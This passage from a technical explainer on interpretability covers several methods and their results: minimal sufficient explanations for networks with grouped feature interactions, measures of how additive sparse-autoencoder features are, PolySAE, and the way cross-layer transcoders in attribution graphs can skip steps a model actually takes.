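This helps because worst cases add up again, now by component. For each component and each choice of free features within it, a verifier bounds the loss, which is how far the component's output can move towards the opposite decision. A set is strongly sufficient exactly when these losses total no more than the score's distance from zero. An integer program, which optimizes over yes-or-no choices, then finds the smallest such set. The algorithm solves it once with the lower bounds on the losses and once with the upper bounds. If the two sets differ in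 size, it tightens the bounds and repeats.

The number of rounds grows linearly with model size. However, each verifier query and each integer program can be NP-hard, and a component with k features has 2ᵏ choices of free features. The method is therefore practical only for small components.

### Lists that split into small groups

The stricter condition is unnecessary if the listed sets form small separate groups. Refaeli and colleagues link any two features that share a component and merge each connected group into one larger component. Each feature then belongs to only one component, so strong and ordinary sufficiency are equivalent, and the algorithm finds the true smallest explanation. In the example, all three features merge into one group, and the set that failed the stricter test now passes.

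The size of the largest group matters, not the number of interactions. A chain of pairs (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) and so on has few interactions for its length but links every feature into a single group.

### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues trained two networks on each of nine tabular datasets, one with all possible feature pairs and one with pairs in small groups. The table compares their algorithm with whichever of two greedy searches did better on size and, separately, on time. Explanation sizes are average percentages of the features, and times are average seconds per explanation.

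| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs / small groups | All pairs: size, new vs greedy | All pairs: time, new vs greedy | Small groups: size, new vs greedy | Small groups: time, new vs greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86.4% / 86.5% | 25.7 vs 45.2 | 63 vs 2,200 | 19.5 vs 23.7 | 867 vs 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 92.3% / 91.6% | 33.5 vs 36.3 | 61 vs 1,137 | 23.5 vs 29.1 | 243 vs 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 98.3% / 98.3% | 4.0 vs 2.7 | 127 vs 3,082 | 1.6 vs 1.7 | 46 vs 166 |
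| California Housing | 88.9% / 87.8% | 19.7 vs 16.0 | 72 vs 18 | 15.7 vs 15.8 | 50 vs 10 |
| COMPAS | 67.4% / 68.0% | 50.6 vs 39.9 | 26 vs 1,806 | 19.7 vs 23.7 | 40 vs 168 |
| Diabetes | 72.7% / 72.7% | 10.2 vs 9.8 | 38 vs 142 | 8.8 vs 9.7 | 69 vs 59 |
| German Credit | 72.5% / 72.5% | 64.9 vs 73.9 | 137 vs 3,550 | 31.3 vs 54.8 | 216 vs 1,620 |
| Heart Disease | 85.3% / 85.3% | 29.1 vs 27.1 | 131 vs 2,766 | 18.9 vs 24.5 | 183 vs 921 |
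| HELOC (credit) | 72.5% / 74.1% | 38.4 vs 72.0 | 910 vs 3,596 | 21.1 vs 55.2 | 710 vs 2,991 |

With small groups, the new algorithm gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets, as the theory requires. With all pairs, it did so on only four, because it has to meet the stricter condition. The largest gaps are the least certain, since many greedy searches reached the time limit of about an hour. On German Credit with all pairs, one of the two greedy searches finished for only 4 of 200 inputs.

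Restricting the network to small groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Allowing all pairwise interactions raised accuracy from 86.2% with no interactions to 88.9% on California Housing, and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS. It made no difference on Heart Disease.

Larger interactions took much more computation to explain. On Bike Sharing, going from pairs to sets of four raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the algorithm then produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 32% of inputs.

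Groups chosen from data can also be small. Refaeli and colleagues used Enouen and Liu's method to choose the interactions for two datasets, and the largest groups had only three or four features. Accuracy was about three percentage points lower than an ordinary network's, but the test sets were so small that this amounts to four more people misclassified for Diabetes and two more for Heart Disease.

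### What a short certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only the stated range, which in the main tests let continuous features move by 0.1 standard deviations. On Diabetes, an exhaustive search found that the smallest sufficient set had 0.62 features on average, so it was empty for at least 38% of people. An empty set means that no permitted change alters the decision, which is useful to know but does not show which features led to the decision. When Refaeli and colleagues let continuous features vary over their whole observed range on Heart Disease, the average explanation grew from 29% of the features to 61%.

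The algorithm searched only for strongly sufficient sets, so the smallest explanation it found may not be the smallest sufficient set. For one heart patient whom the all-pairs model classified as healthy, it returned five features, including chest-pain type and angina during exercise, while a greedy search returned eight. This result does not rule out a smaller ordinary explanation, although the paper concludes that none with four or fewer features exists. On California Housing, where exhaustive search was feasible, the smallest strongly sufficient sets averaged 1.57 features and the smallest sufficient sets averaged 1.26.

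The list of five features also doesn't show which of them interact. That information is in the network's components, and two networks with different interactions could produce the same five features for this patient.

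## Whether a language model's internal features have additive effects

Unlike the networks in the previous section, an ordinary language model has no fixed list of interactions. The features that researchers most want to combine are internal ones, usually found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations, and steer a model by adding a feature's direction to them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ablate features one at a time, but many uses of features involve changing several at once. For example, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues removed the features for China and for capitals and amplified those for Nigeria and for languages, which changed the model's answer to "English". Researchers can predict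 such results from tests of single features only if the features' effects roughly add up.

The effects of a language model's internal features may not be additive. Petrova, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that changing the activations at an early layer produces a step-like change at the final layer. Two changes that are each slightly too small to trigger the step would therefore have little effect separately but a large effect together.

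### The SAE Additivity Residual

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measure how far the effects of SAE features are from additive. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one layer and token. They keep a random subset, subtract the contributions of the others, run the remaining layers and record a score, usually the difference between the logits of two possible answers. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features reproduces the original output.

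Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sample 384 of them per prompt, fit simple models to 256 and test the models on the other 128. A first-order model has 17 parameters: a constant and one effect for each feature. A pairwise model adds 120 more, one for each pair of features.

The SAE Additivity Residual of order r, or SARᵣ, is the share of the output's variance that the best model of order r leaves unexplained:

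SARᵣ = (mean squared error of the best order-r model) / (variance of the output),

with both taken over random subsets. An SAR₁ of 0.05 means that single-feature effects explain 95% of the variance.

Ma and colleagues prove that if each feature is kept independently with probability one half, SARᵣ is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions among more than r features. In the terms used for SPEX, SARᵣ is the share of the squared Fourier coefficients on sets larger than r, excluding the constant. The review model had coefficients of 1 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. Their squares are 1, 0.0625 and 0.5625, so SAR₁ is 0.5625/1.625, or about 0.35.

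A second theorem concerns ranking, which matters when choosing the best combination of features. The best additive model of the review example predicts −1.25 for "not" and −0.75 for "not good", but the true outputs are −0.5 and −1.5, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues define the ordering error as the share of all squared differences between outputs that comes from such reversals, and they prove that it cannot exceed SARᵣ for the best order-r model. In the review example, the ordering error is about 0.04, well below the limit of 0.35.

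### How large the leftover interactions were

The main tests cover six behaviours in each of three language models, for 18 settings in total, at a layer about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. Each setting used 1,000 prompts, and the median SAR₁ ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across settings. Single-feature effects therefore explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt in every setting.

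Earlier layers usually had larger residuals. At the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues sampled in these models, SAR₁ was 11 to 32%. One likely reason is that more nonlinear layers remain to process the change. But for copying a repeated name in Llama-3.1 8B, SAR₁ rose from 4.5% at layer 21 to 26% at layer 27.

SAR₁ also depends on the size of the change. When the researchers subtracted only half of each removed contribution, it fell in eight of nine settings. We would expect this from a smooth function, where halving two changes halves their separate effects but quarters their interaction.

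Even with a small residual, the first-order model can be wrong in ordinary use. People often ablate one or two features, but only 137 of the 65,536 subsets in the test lack two features or fewer. The model also predicted the wrong direction of change from the original output for 5 to 13% of the test subsets. And Ma and colleagues fit a new model for every prompt, so SAR₁ could be zero in two prompts even if a feature's effect depends on context, raising the output in one and lowering it in the other.

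### Rotated features

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the low residuals depend on using SAE features. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures that span the same directions and have the same total. With three contributions a, b and c, one such rotation is

(2a + 2b − c)/3, (2b + 2c − a)/3 and (2c + 2a − b)/3,

which still add up to a + b + c. Randomly keeping half of the mixtures changes the activation by the same average amount as before, with the same variance in every direction. The table gives the median SAR₁ in percent over 100 prompts, first for the SAE features and then for the rotations:

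| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 4.1 / 8.3 | 2.3 / 5.8 | 5.9 / 16.6 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 3.3 / 7.6 | 2.2 / 12.0 | 1.9 / 7.0 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.9 / 8.1 | 2.4 / 14.1 | 10.9 / 14.9 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.6 / 9.4 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 8.0 / 13.8 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 2.1 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 3.8 | 4.9 / 7.9 |
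| Comparing two numbers | 2.2 / 3.2 | 6.5 / 6.6 | 6.3 / 17.8 |

The SAE features had the lower residual in all 18 settings, typically by a factor of about two, although the difference was negligible for comparing numbers in Mistral.

This shows that the choice of features affects how additive a model looks, but not that later layers use SAE features as their units. Suppose the output is the square of the total amount of a, and a has size 3. As a single feature, a is either present or absent, so the output is 9 or 0 and no interaction is possible. In the rotation above, the three mixtures contain 2, −1 and 2 units of a. Squaring their sum creates interactions between them, and SAR₁ rises from 0 to 0.23. SAE features could therefore look more additive than random rotations just because the SAE puts one strong effect into one feature.

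### What pairs add

The additive model already ranked most subsets correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs on the test subsets. Adding pair terms improved predictions in all 18 settings and raised the average correlation to 0.996. When the researchers used each model to pick the test subset with the highest output, the chosen subset fell short of the true highest by an average of 2.7% of the output's range with the additive model and 0.5% with pair terms. Models with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms in place of the pairs did worse, so the improvement came not just from having more terms.

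The paper's abstract also reports gains on five benchmarks, where pairwise models chose combinations that gave the correct answer a higher probability and stayed closer to the original response. The abstract gives no figures for these gains, but detailed figures are available for a separate steering experiment. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations of them by measuring the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The first-order model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, while the pairwise model left 39%. The rank correlation was 0.59 for the first-order model and 0.78 for the pairwise model.

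These residuals are far larger than those in the main tests, but this experiment adds features instead of removing them, spreads them over 16 layers and measures accuracy instead of logits. Like probability, accuracy can show an interaction even when the effects on the logits are additive. If the right answer trails by 1 logit and two features each raise it by 0.6, the model's answer changes only when both are added.

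The gain from adding pairs was also uneven. In chemistry, the residual fell from 0.92 to 0.57, but in law it rose from 0.77 to 0.93, and the pairwise model did worse than the first-order one in five of the 14 subjects. A pairwise model can always match a first-order one on the data used to fit it, so its worse results come from estimating too many terms from too few combinations. Fitting the first-order model to 256 combinations instead of 512 raised its residual for the same 16 features from 0.64 to 0.78.

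### Product terms in the decoder

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) addresses interactions within the representation. An ordinary SAE's decoder, which turns the active features back into activations, is additive by design. The paper argues that this is a poor fit for combined meanings. "Starbucks" means more than "star" plus "coffee", so an ordinary SAE must either give the company its own feature or represent it as a star and a coffee that happen to occur together.

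PolySAE keeps the usual encoder, which decides how active each feature is, but adds products to the decoder:

reconstruction = constant + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are directions for single features, pairs and triples. When both "star" and "coffee" are active, their product adds a third direction, which could stand for the brand.

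PolySAE's reconstruction depends only on how strongly each feature is active. If "star" and "coffee" are as active on a token unrelated to Starbucks as they are in the example, and no other feature differs, PolySAE adds the same brand direction. The paper does not discuss this limit.

Learning a separate direction for each pair would be impractical, since 16,384 features have about 134 million pairs. PolySAE instead gives each feature a short list of weights, 64 for pairs in GPT-2 Small. It forms 64 weighted sums of the active features, squares each sum and multiplies each square by a learned direction. Squaring produces the products. For two features with weights 0.5 and 0.2, for example,

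(0.5z₁ + 0.2z₂)² = 0.25z₁² + 0.04z₂² + 0.2z₁z₂.

Cubing gives the triples in the same way. For GPT-2 Small, this adds about 690,000 parameters to an SAE with 25 million, or just under 3%. But pairs cannot have independent interactions, because they all share the same 64 directions. The squares also include terms such as z₁², which are not interactions.

### Results with PolySAE

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in 12 set-ups, using three types of SAE on each of four language models. In the probing test, a classifier had to recognize properties of a text, such as its topic or language, from the strength of one feature. They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. PolySAE had the higher average F1 in every set-up, and the gain was about 8 points overall. It was smallest on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, at about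 3 points.

With five features instead of one, PolySAE's average gain is about 5.5 points, going by the paper's figures, and the ordinary SAE is 7 points ahead in one of the Gemma set-ups. So part of PolySAE's effect is to concentrate information in fewer features. The classifier also uses only the feature strengths, not the product terms, so the test shows that training with products changed the individual features, but not that the products represent combined meanings.

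Reconstruction is the more direct test, and PolySAE had no advantage on it. Its error was slightly higher in seven set-ups, lower in three and equal in two. An ordinary SAE is a PolySAE with its product terms set to zero, so the best possible PolySAE must reconstruct its training data at least as well as an ordinary SAE. The error did not generally fall, which suggests that either products account for little of the activations or training did not find the best solution.

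Koromilas and colleagues also argue that the products capture more than co-occurrence. The strength of a pair's interaction was almost uncorrelated with how often the two features were active together (r = 0.06), whereas for an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features' strengths was highly correlated with how often they were active together (r = 0.82). But the SAE result is unsurprising, since covariance is itself a measure of being active together. The correlation for interaction strength would also be low if the shared directions gave arbitrary interactions to features that are rarely active together.

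They then asked GPT-4o mini to rate how well example sentences matched the combined concept. Of 70,000 pairs, 12% scored above 0.9. Both features were active in every example sentence, so some high ratings may still reflect co-occurrence.

The PolySAE paper reports a steering test in which the directions of two features were added to GPT-2 Small's activations. With PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. However, the test used only the two single-feature directions, without the product term, so it doesn't show whether the product term is useful.

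### Adding in the representation and adding in the output

PolySAE examines whether activations are sums of feature directions, while SAR examines whether removing features has additive effects on the output, and either can be true without the other.

Suppose an activation is the sum of a "star" direction and a "coffee" direction, each with strength 0 or 1. If the next layer computes ReLU(star + coffee − 1), the two features' effects interact even though the representation is additive. Now suppose the activation also contains a brand direction proportional to the product of the two strengths, and all later layers are linear. Ma and colleagues' method would remove "star" by subtracting only the star direction, leaving the brand direction unchanged. SAR₁ would be zero even though the representation contains a product. The low residuals in their experiments are therefore not evidence against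 the kind of interaction that PolySAE models.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests the representation by adding adjectives to a noun. If features accumulate, "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and gain those of "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this on artificial data, but in language models the set of active features changed in ways that did not match people's judgements of how much the meaning had changed. A top-k SAE cannot pass such a test, because it always keeps the same number of features active and each new one must displace another. PolySAE's experiments used only SAEs that fix the number of active features, either per token or on average over a batch.

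An SAE can also fail to show additivity that is present. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* studies a small transformer trained to retrieve facts about people. The paper found that the model stores a person and a relation together as an almost exact sum and uses that sum to find the answer, but SAEs did not recover the sum as clean single features.

SAR also depends on the SAE and on which of its features are selected. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and found that reconstruction error hardly predicted how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong (correlations of −0.11 to −0.01). SAR₁ predicted this error rate better (0.27 to 0.43), partly because SAR₁ and the error rate both measure errors of the same additive model. Increasing the number of selected features from 6 to 20 raised SAR₁ from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying names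 and from 4.6% to 8.7% for comparing numbers.

Even the order of an interaction can depend on the SAE. For the same activation in the same model, one SAE may represent Starbucks through "star" and "coffee", which would give a pair interaction, while another may have a single feature for the company, which would give a single-feature effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that SAE features are neither complete nor indivisible. If so, there is no standard list of features for choosing between the two descriptions.

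## Tracing features through layers: attribution graphs and skipped steps

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to turn one prompt into one output token. Most of its nodes are internal features, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. The experiments in the previous section measured how features at one layer affect the output, but did not identify the steps in between. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published the method in March 2025. Their graphs describe a simplified copy of the model, so a graph can be wrong about the model's steps even when the copy produces the same output.

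### Replacing the MLPs

To build the copy, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* used a separate, per-layer transcoder for each MLP, while Ameisen and colleagues use the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) mentioned in the first section. The activity of the features at layer ℓ is

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ)),

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream at that layer and E(ℓ) is a table of learned weights, the encoder. JumpReLU returns its input when that exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. The predicted MLP output is

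y(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ,

where D(k→ℓ) holds the directions that features from layer k write to layer ℓ, called decoder vectors.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens attribution graphs because its features can write to many layers. In an example about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Models often strengthen the same feature over successive layers, and a CLT can represent the whole series once. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

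Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the largest CLT for the research model replaced all of its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the score.

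### Making the edges linear

Matching the model half the time is not enough to explain a particular prompt, so the researchers build a "local" copy for each prompt. They hold attention patterns and normalization fixed and add the CLT's error at every layer and token back in as a constant, so the local copy reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. That match holds by construction, like the match between Möbius coefficients and a model's outputs, so it is not evidence that the copy works the same way as the original model.

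With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinear parts left are the features' thresholds. The input to each threshold is a plain sum, and each edge is one term of it:

edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

The weight covers every linear route from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads, including routes through the fixed attention patterns. If s has activity 2 and the weight is 0.5, the edge has value 2 × 0.5 = 1. Edges can also start from the prompt's tokens or the error terms, and they end at features or output logits.

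A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings.

Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score to measure how much of the computation a graph covers. The score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features, rather than starting at an error term. On one example prompt, the CLT's graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph scored 0.37.

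### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph showed the two-step route and a shortcut, both leading to features that promote "Austin". In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital.

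The researchers tested this by changing the features in the original model:

| Change | Effect on other features | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" barely changes | – |
| Suppress "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |
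| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | Sacramento |

The researchers took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping these in for the Texas features gave the strongest evidence for the two steps, because a model that relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento".

The effects on other features are weaker evidence. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so the researchers fix the altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let only later layers respond. This makes the direct effects up to that layer match the graph automatically, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from that quarter.

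In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in each graph, one at a time. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same small changes to the local copy and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

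### What linear edges leave out

Suppose two features each send an edge of 1 to a third. The third feature's input is 2, but its response to either feature alone depends on its threshold, which the edges do not show:

| Threshold | Activity with neither | Activity with one | Activity with both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

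With a threshold of 0.5, either feature alone activates the third, while a threshold of 1.5 requires both. The graph has the same two edges in both cases, so a summary such as "these two features activate the third" could describe an OR or an AND. In the OR case, the two features' effects on the third's strength also add up exactly, so they interact in whether it is active but not in how active it is.

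Removing the inputs one at a time and then together resolves the ambiguity. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applies this test to connections between a model's components. It distinguishes AND and OR from a third type, the adder, whose inputs contribute independently. Removing one connection from an AND did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one from an OR did little damage. Removing two from an adder did much more damage than removing one.

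The Dallas tests do not show which type combines "Texas" with "capital". Suppose the Texas features add 2 to the logit of every city in Texas, and the capital features add 2 to the logit of every state capital. Austin gets 4, while Houston and Sacramento get 2 each. Without the Texas features, Austin ties with the other capitals, and without the capital features, it ties with the other cities in Texas. This fits the published answers, but the interaction in Austin's logit is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. To measure the interaction, the researchers would also need to suppress both groups together and compare the logits.

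Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activity, because setting them to zero often changes the answer too little. Features are never negative in ordinary use, so tests with this baseline don't measure the effect of a feature's absence.

As the last row of the table shows, the graph also omits any feature that stays below its threshold, even if that feature's inactivity determines the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that promote declining to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have left out the suppressed features.

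The linear sums also limit what a feature can detect in one step. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. In one step, its input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for the first two pairs have the same total as its inputs for the last two. If both of the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the last two must be as well, and the feature will also be active for a wrong sum. It therefore needs an intermediate step.

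For 36 + 59, the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contained an intermediate step, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature fed others for sums ending in 5, while a separate route estimated the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

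### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

A graph can also omit a step because the CLT never learned it. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues test this on a small network whose steps they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

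If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for c and d with g and h. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which equals 1 only if both pairs differ. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i = 2 − 1 = 1. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only e is 1, so i = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with up to 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected a case in which one of the XORs was false. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered the second step.

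The CLT reproduces the network's outputs but not its mechanism. With input (1, −1, 1, −1), erasing e after the first layer makes the real network's second layer compute 1 − 1 = 0, which changes the answer. In the CLT, a first-layer feature has already produced the answer, so erasing e doesn't change it. Someone who summarized the CLT's graph would report that the network had memorized four combinations of four inputs, although it actually compares two pairs and then combines the results.

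The CLT makes no errors on these inputs, so all the influence on the output runs through features. The replacement score is therefore a perfect 1 and would not reveal the problem.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

Ameisen and colleagues train a CLT to minimize its reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Each active feature costs an amount proportional to

tanh(c × length of D × activity),

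where c is a constant and D joins all the feature's decoder vectors end to end. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.

Joining the vectors keeps the added penalty for writing to extra layers small. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N, not N. With two layers, and with c and all activities equal to 1, one feature that writes to both layers has a penalty of tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89, while two features that write to one layer each have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. Some CLTs instead use a top-k rule, which keeps a fixed number of features active and adds no penalty for writing to extra layers.

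Some early features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) have to be active anyway, so the CLT can activate fewer features overall by using the early ones to produce output that later features would otherwise produce. The reconstruction error does not penalize skipping the later features, because it depends only on each layer's output and not on the steps that produced it.

The reduction in active features is hard to see in the XOR network itself. On average over the 16 inputs, 1.25 of its five neurons are active, while the CLT uses roughly two features. This is probably because the researchers standardized the activations before training, which shifts the value for "off" away from zero, so a feature may have to be active to produce it.

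### Evidence from larger models

If the penalty has the same effect in real language models, CLTs should have unusually many active features in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers trained them together with a single combined loss.

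They also compared published transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, features from all depths contributed about equally to the output. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a less extreme pattern in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their CLT activates exactly 360 features per token, distributed freely among the layers. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4 on average, and the last layer received only 0.9. Layer 3 received 13.8, although the early layers are much easier to reconstruct than the middle ones. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this high number to the ease of writing to later layers. A JumpReLU CLT, the type that Lange and colleagues used on GPT-2, also peaked at layer 16. The bias towards early layers therefore seems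 real, but it does not always leave the middle layers with few features.

These counts cannot show which steps are missing, so Lange and colleagues also compared two graphs of the same prompt. They traced how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph, features for words about selling combined with features for present-tense verbs in a list. The CLT graph had no equivalent of the verb features and mostly connected the answer directly to the first two layers. The first graph suggests that the model uses general grammar with a small memorized correction, while the second suggests only memorization of the text.

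The verb features do have effects outside the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This suggests that the CLT omitted something the model uses. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unknown, and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

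Circuit tracing gave mixed results on a task with a better-understood mechanism. When GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it favours years after 1711. Earlier research found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it, for many different starting years. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the same model. The CLT had relevant features, but some worked for a much narrower range of starting years than the neurons did. One contributed only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14, and another only when they were 11.

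These features resemble the four memorized combinations in the XOR network. However, Goodfire selected them using only the 1711 prompt, which favours features specific to that year. In ordinary text, the feature for 11 was active in a wider range of contexts.

### Objections to the XOR example

Commenters on an online version of Lange and colleagues' work questioned how much the XOR example shows. One asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different outputs, since a wrong account of the steps matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers liked the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. For example, two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

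The proposed test may also be harder to pass judgement with than it appears. An idealized version of the CLT's shortcut adds up four units, one for each choice of signs in

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3).

This sum equals i whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, not just on the original 16 inputs. The two differ further out, for example at (2, −1, 1, 1), where the network gives i = 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The trained CLT uses JumpReLU units and might fail closer to the original inputs. Even so, testing it on inputs slightly different from the training data might not reveal a skipped step, while erasing e reveals it immediately.

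Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole function, and asked whether the missing step matters. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and that network uses two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that such omissions were what worried them, because the penalty encourages them, and that they were working on more examples.

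There is early evidence against the remedy Lange and colleagues considered most promising, which is to penalize the length of each layer's decoder vector separately. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N instead of √N. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active features were distributed across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. With 80 layers and a limit of five layers, this would also cut the number of decoder tables from 3,240 to about 400, but a CLT could still skip steps within each window.

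### When a transcoder adds a step

Each per-layer transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP, so it cannot skip from one layer's input to a later layer's output. Olah argues that this limits how far the transcoders' mechanism can differ from the model's, just as two sorting programs that had to match in memory after every operation would probably be the same program.

It does not rule out differences within a layer, such as the false unit for a repeated data point, p, in his absolute-value example. The size of the effect depended on the product of how often p appeared and how strongly training penalized active features. The transcoder in that example added a false step, whereas the CLT in the XOR example removed a real one.

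The false unit shows up in the Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each input. For the first three inputs, which all equal 1 at p, the model's table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. Suppose that at p the transcoder instead uses a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which feeds all three outputs. This unit equals 1 at p, so the outputs are correct, but each output now depends on all three inputs, and all nine slopes are 1.

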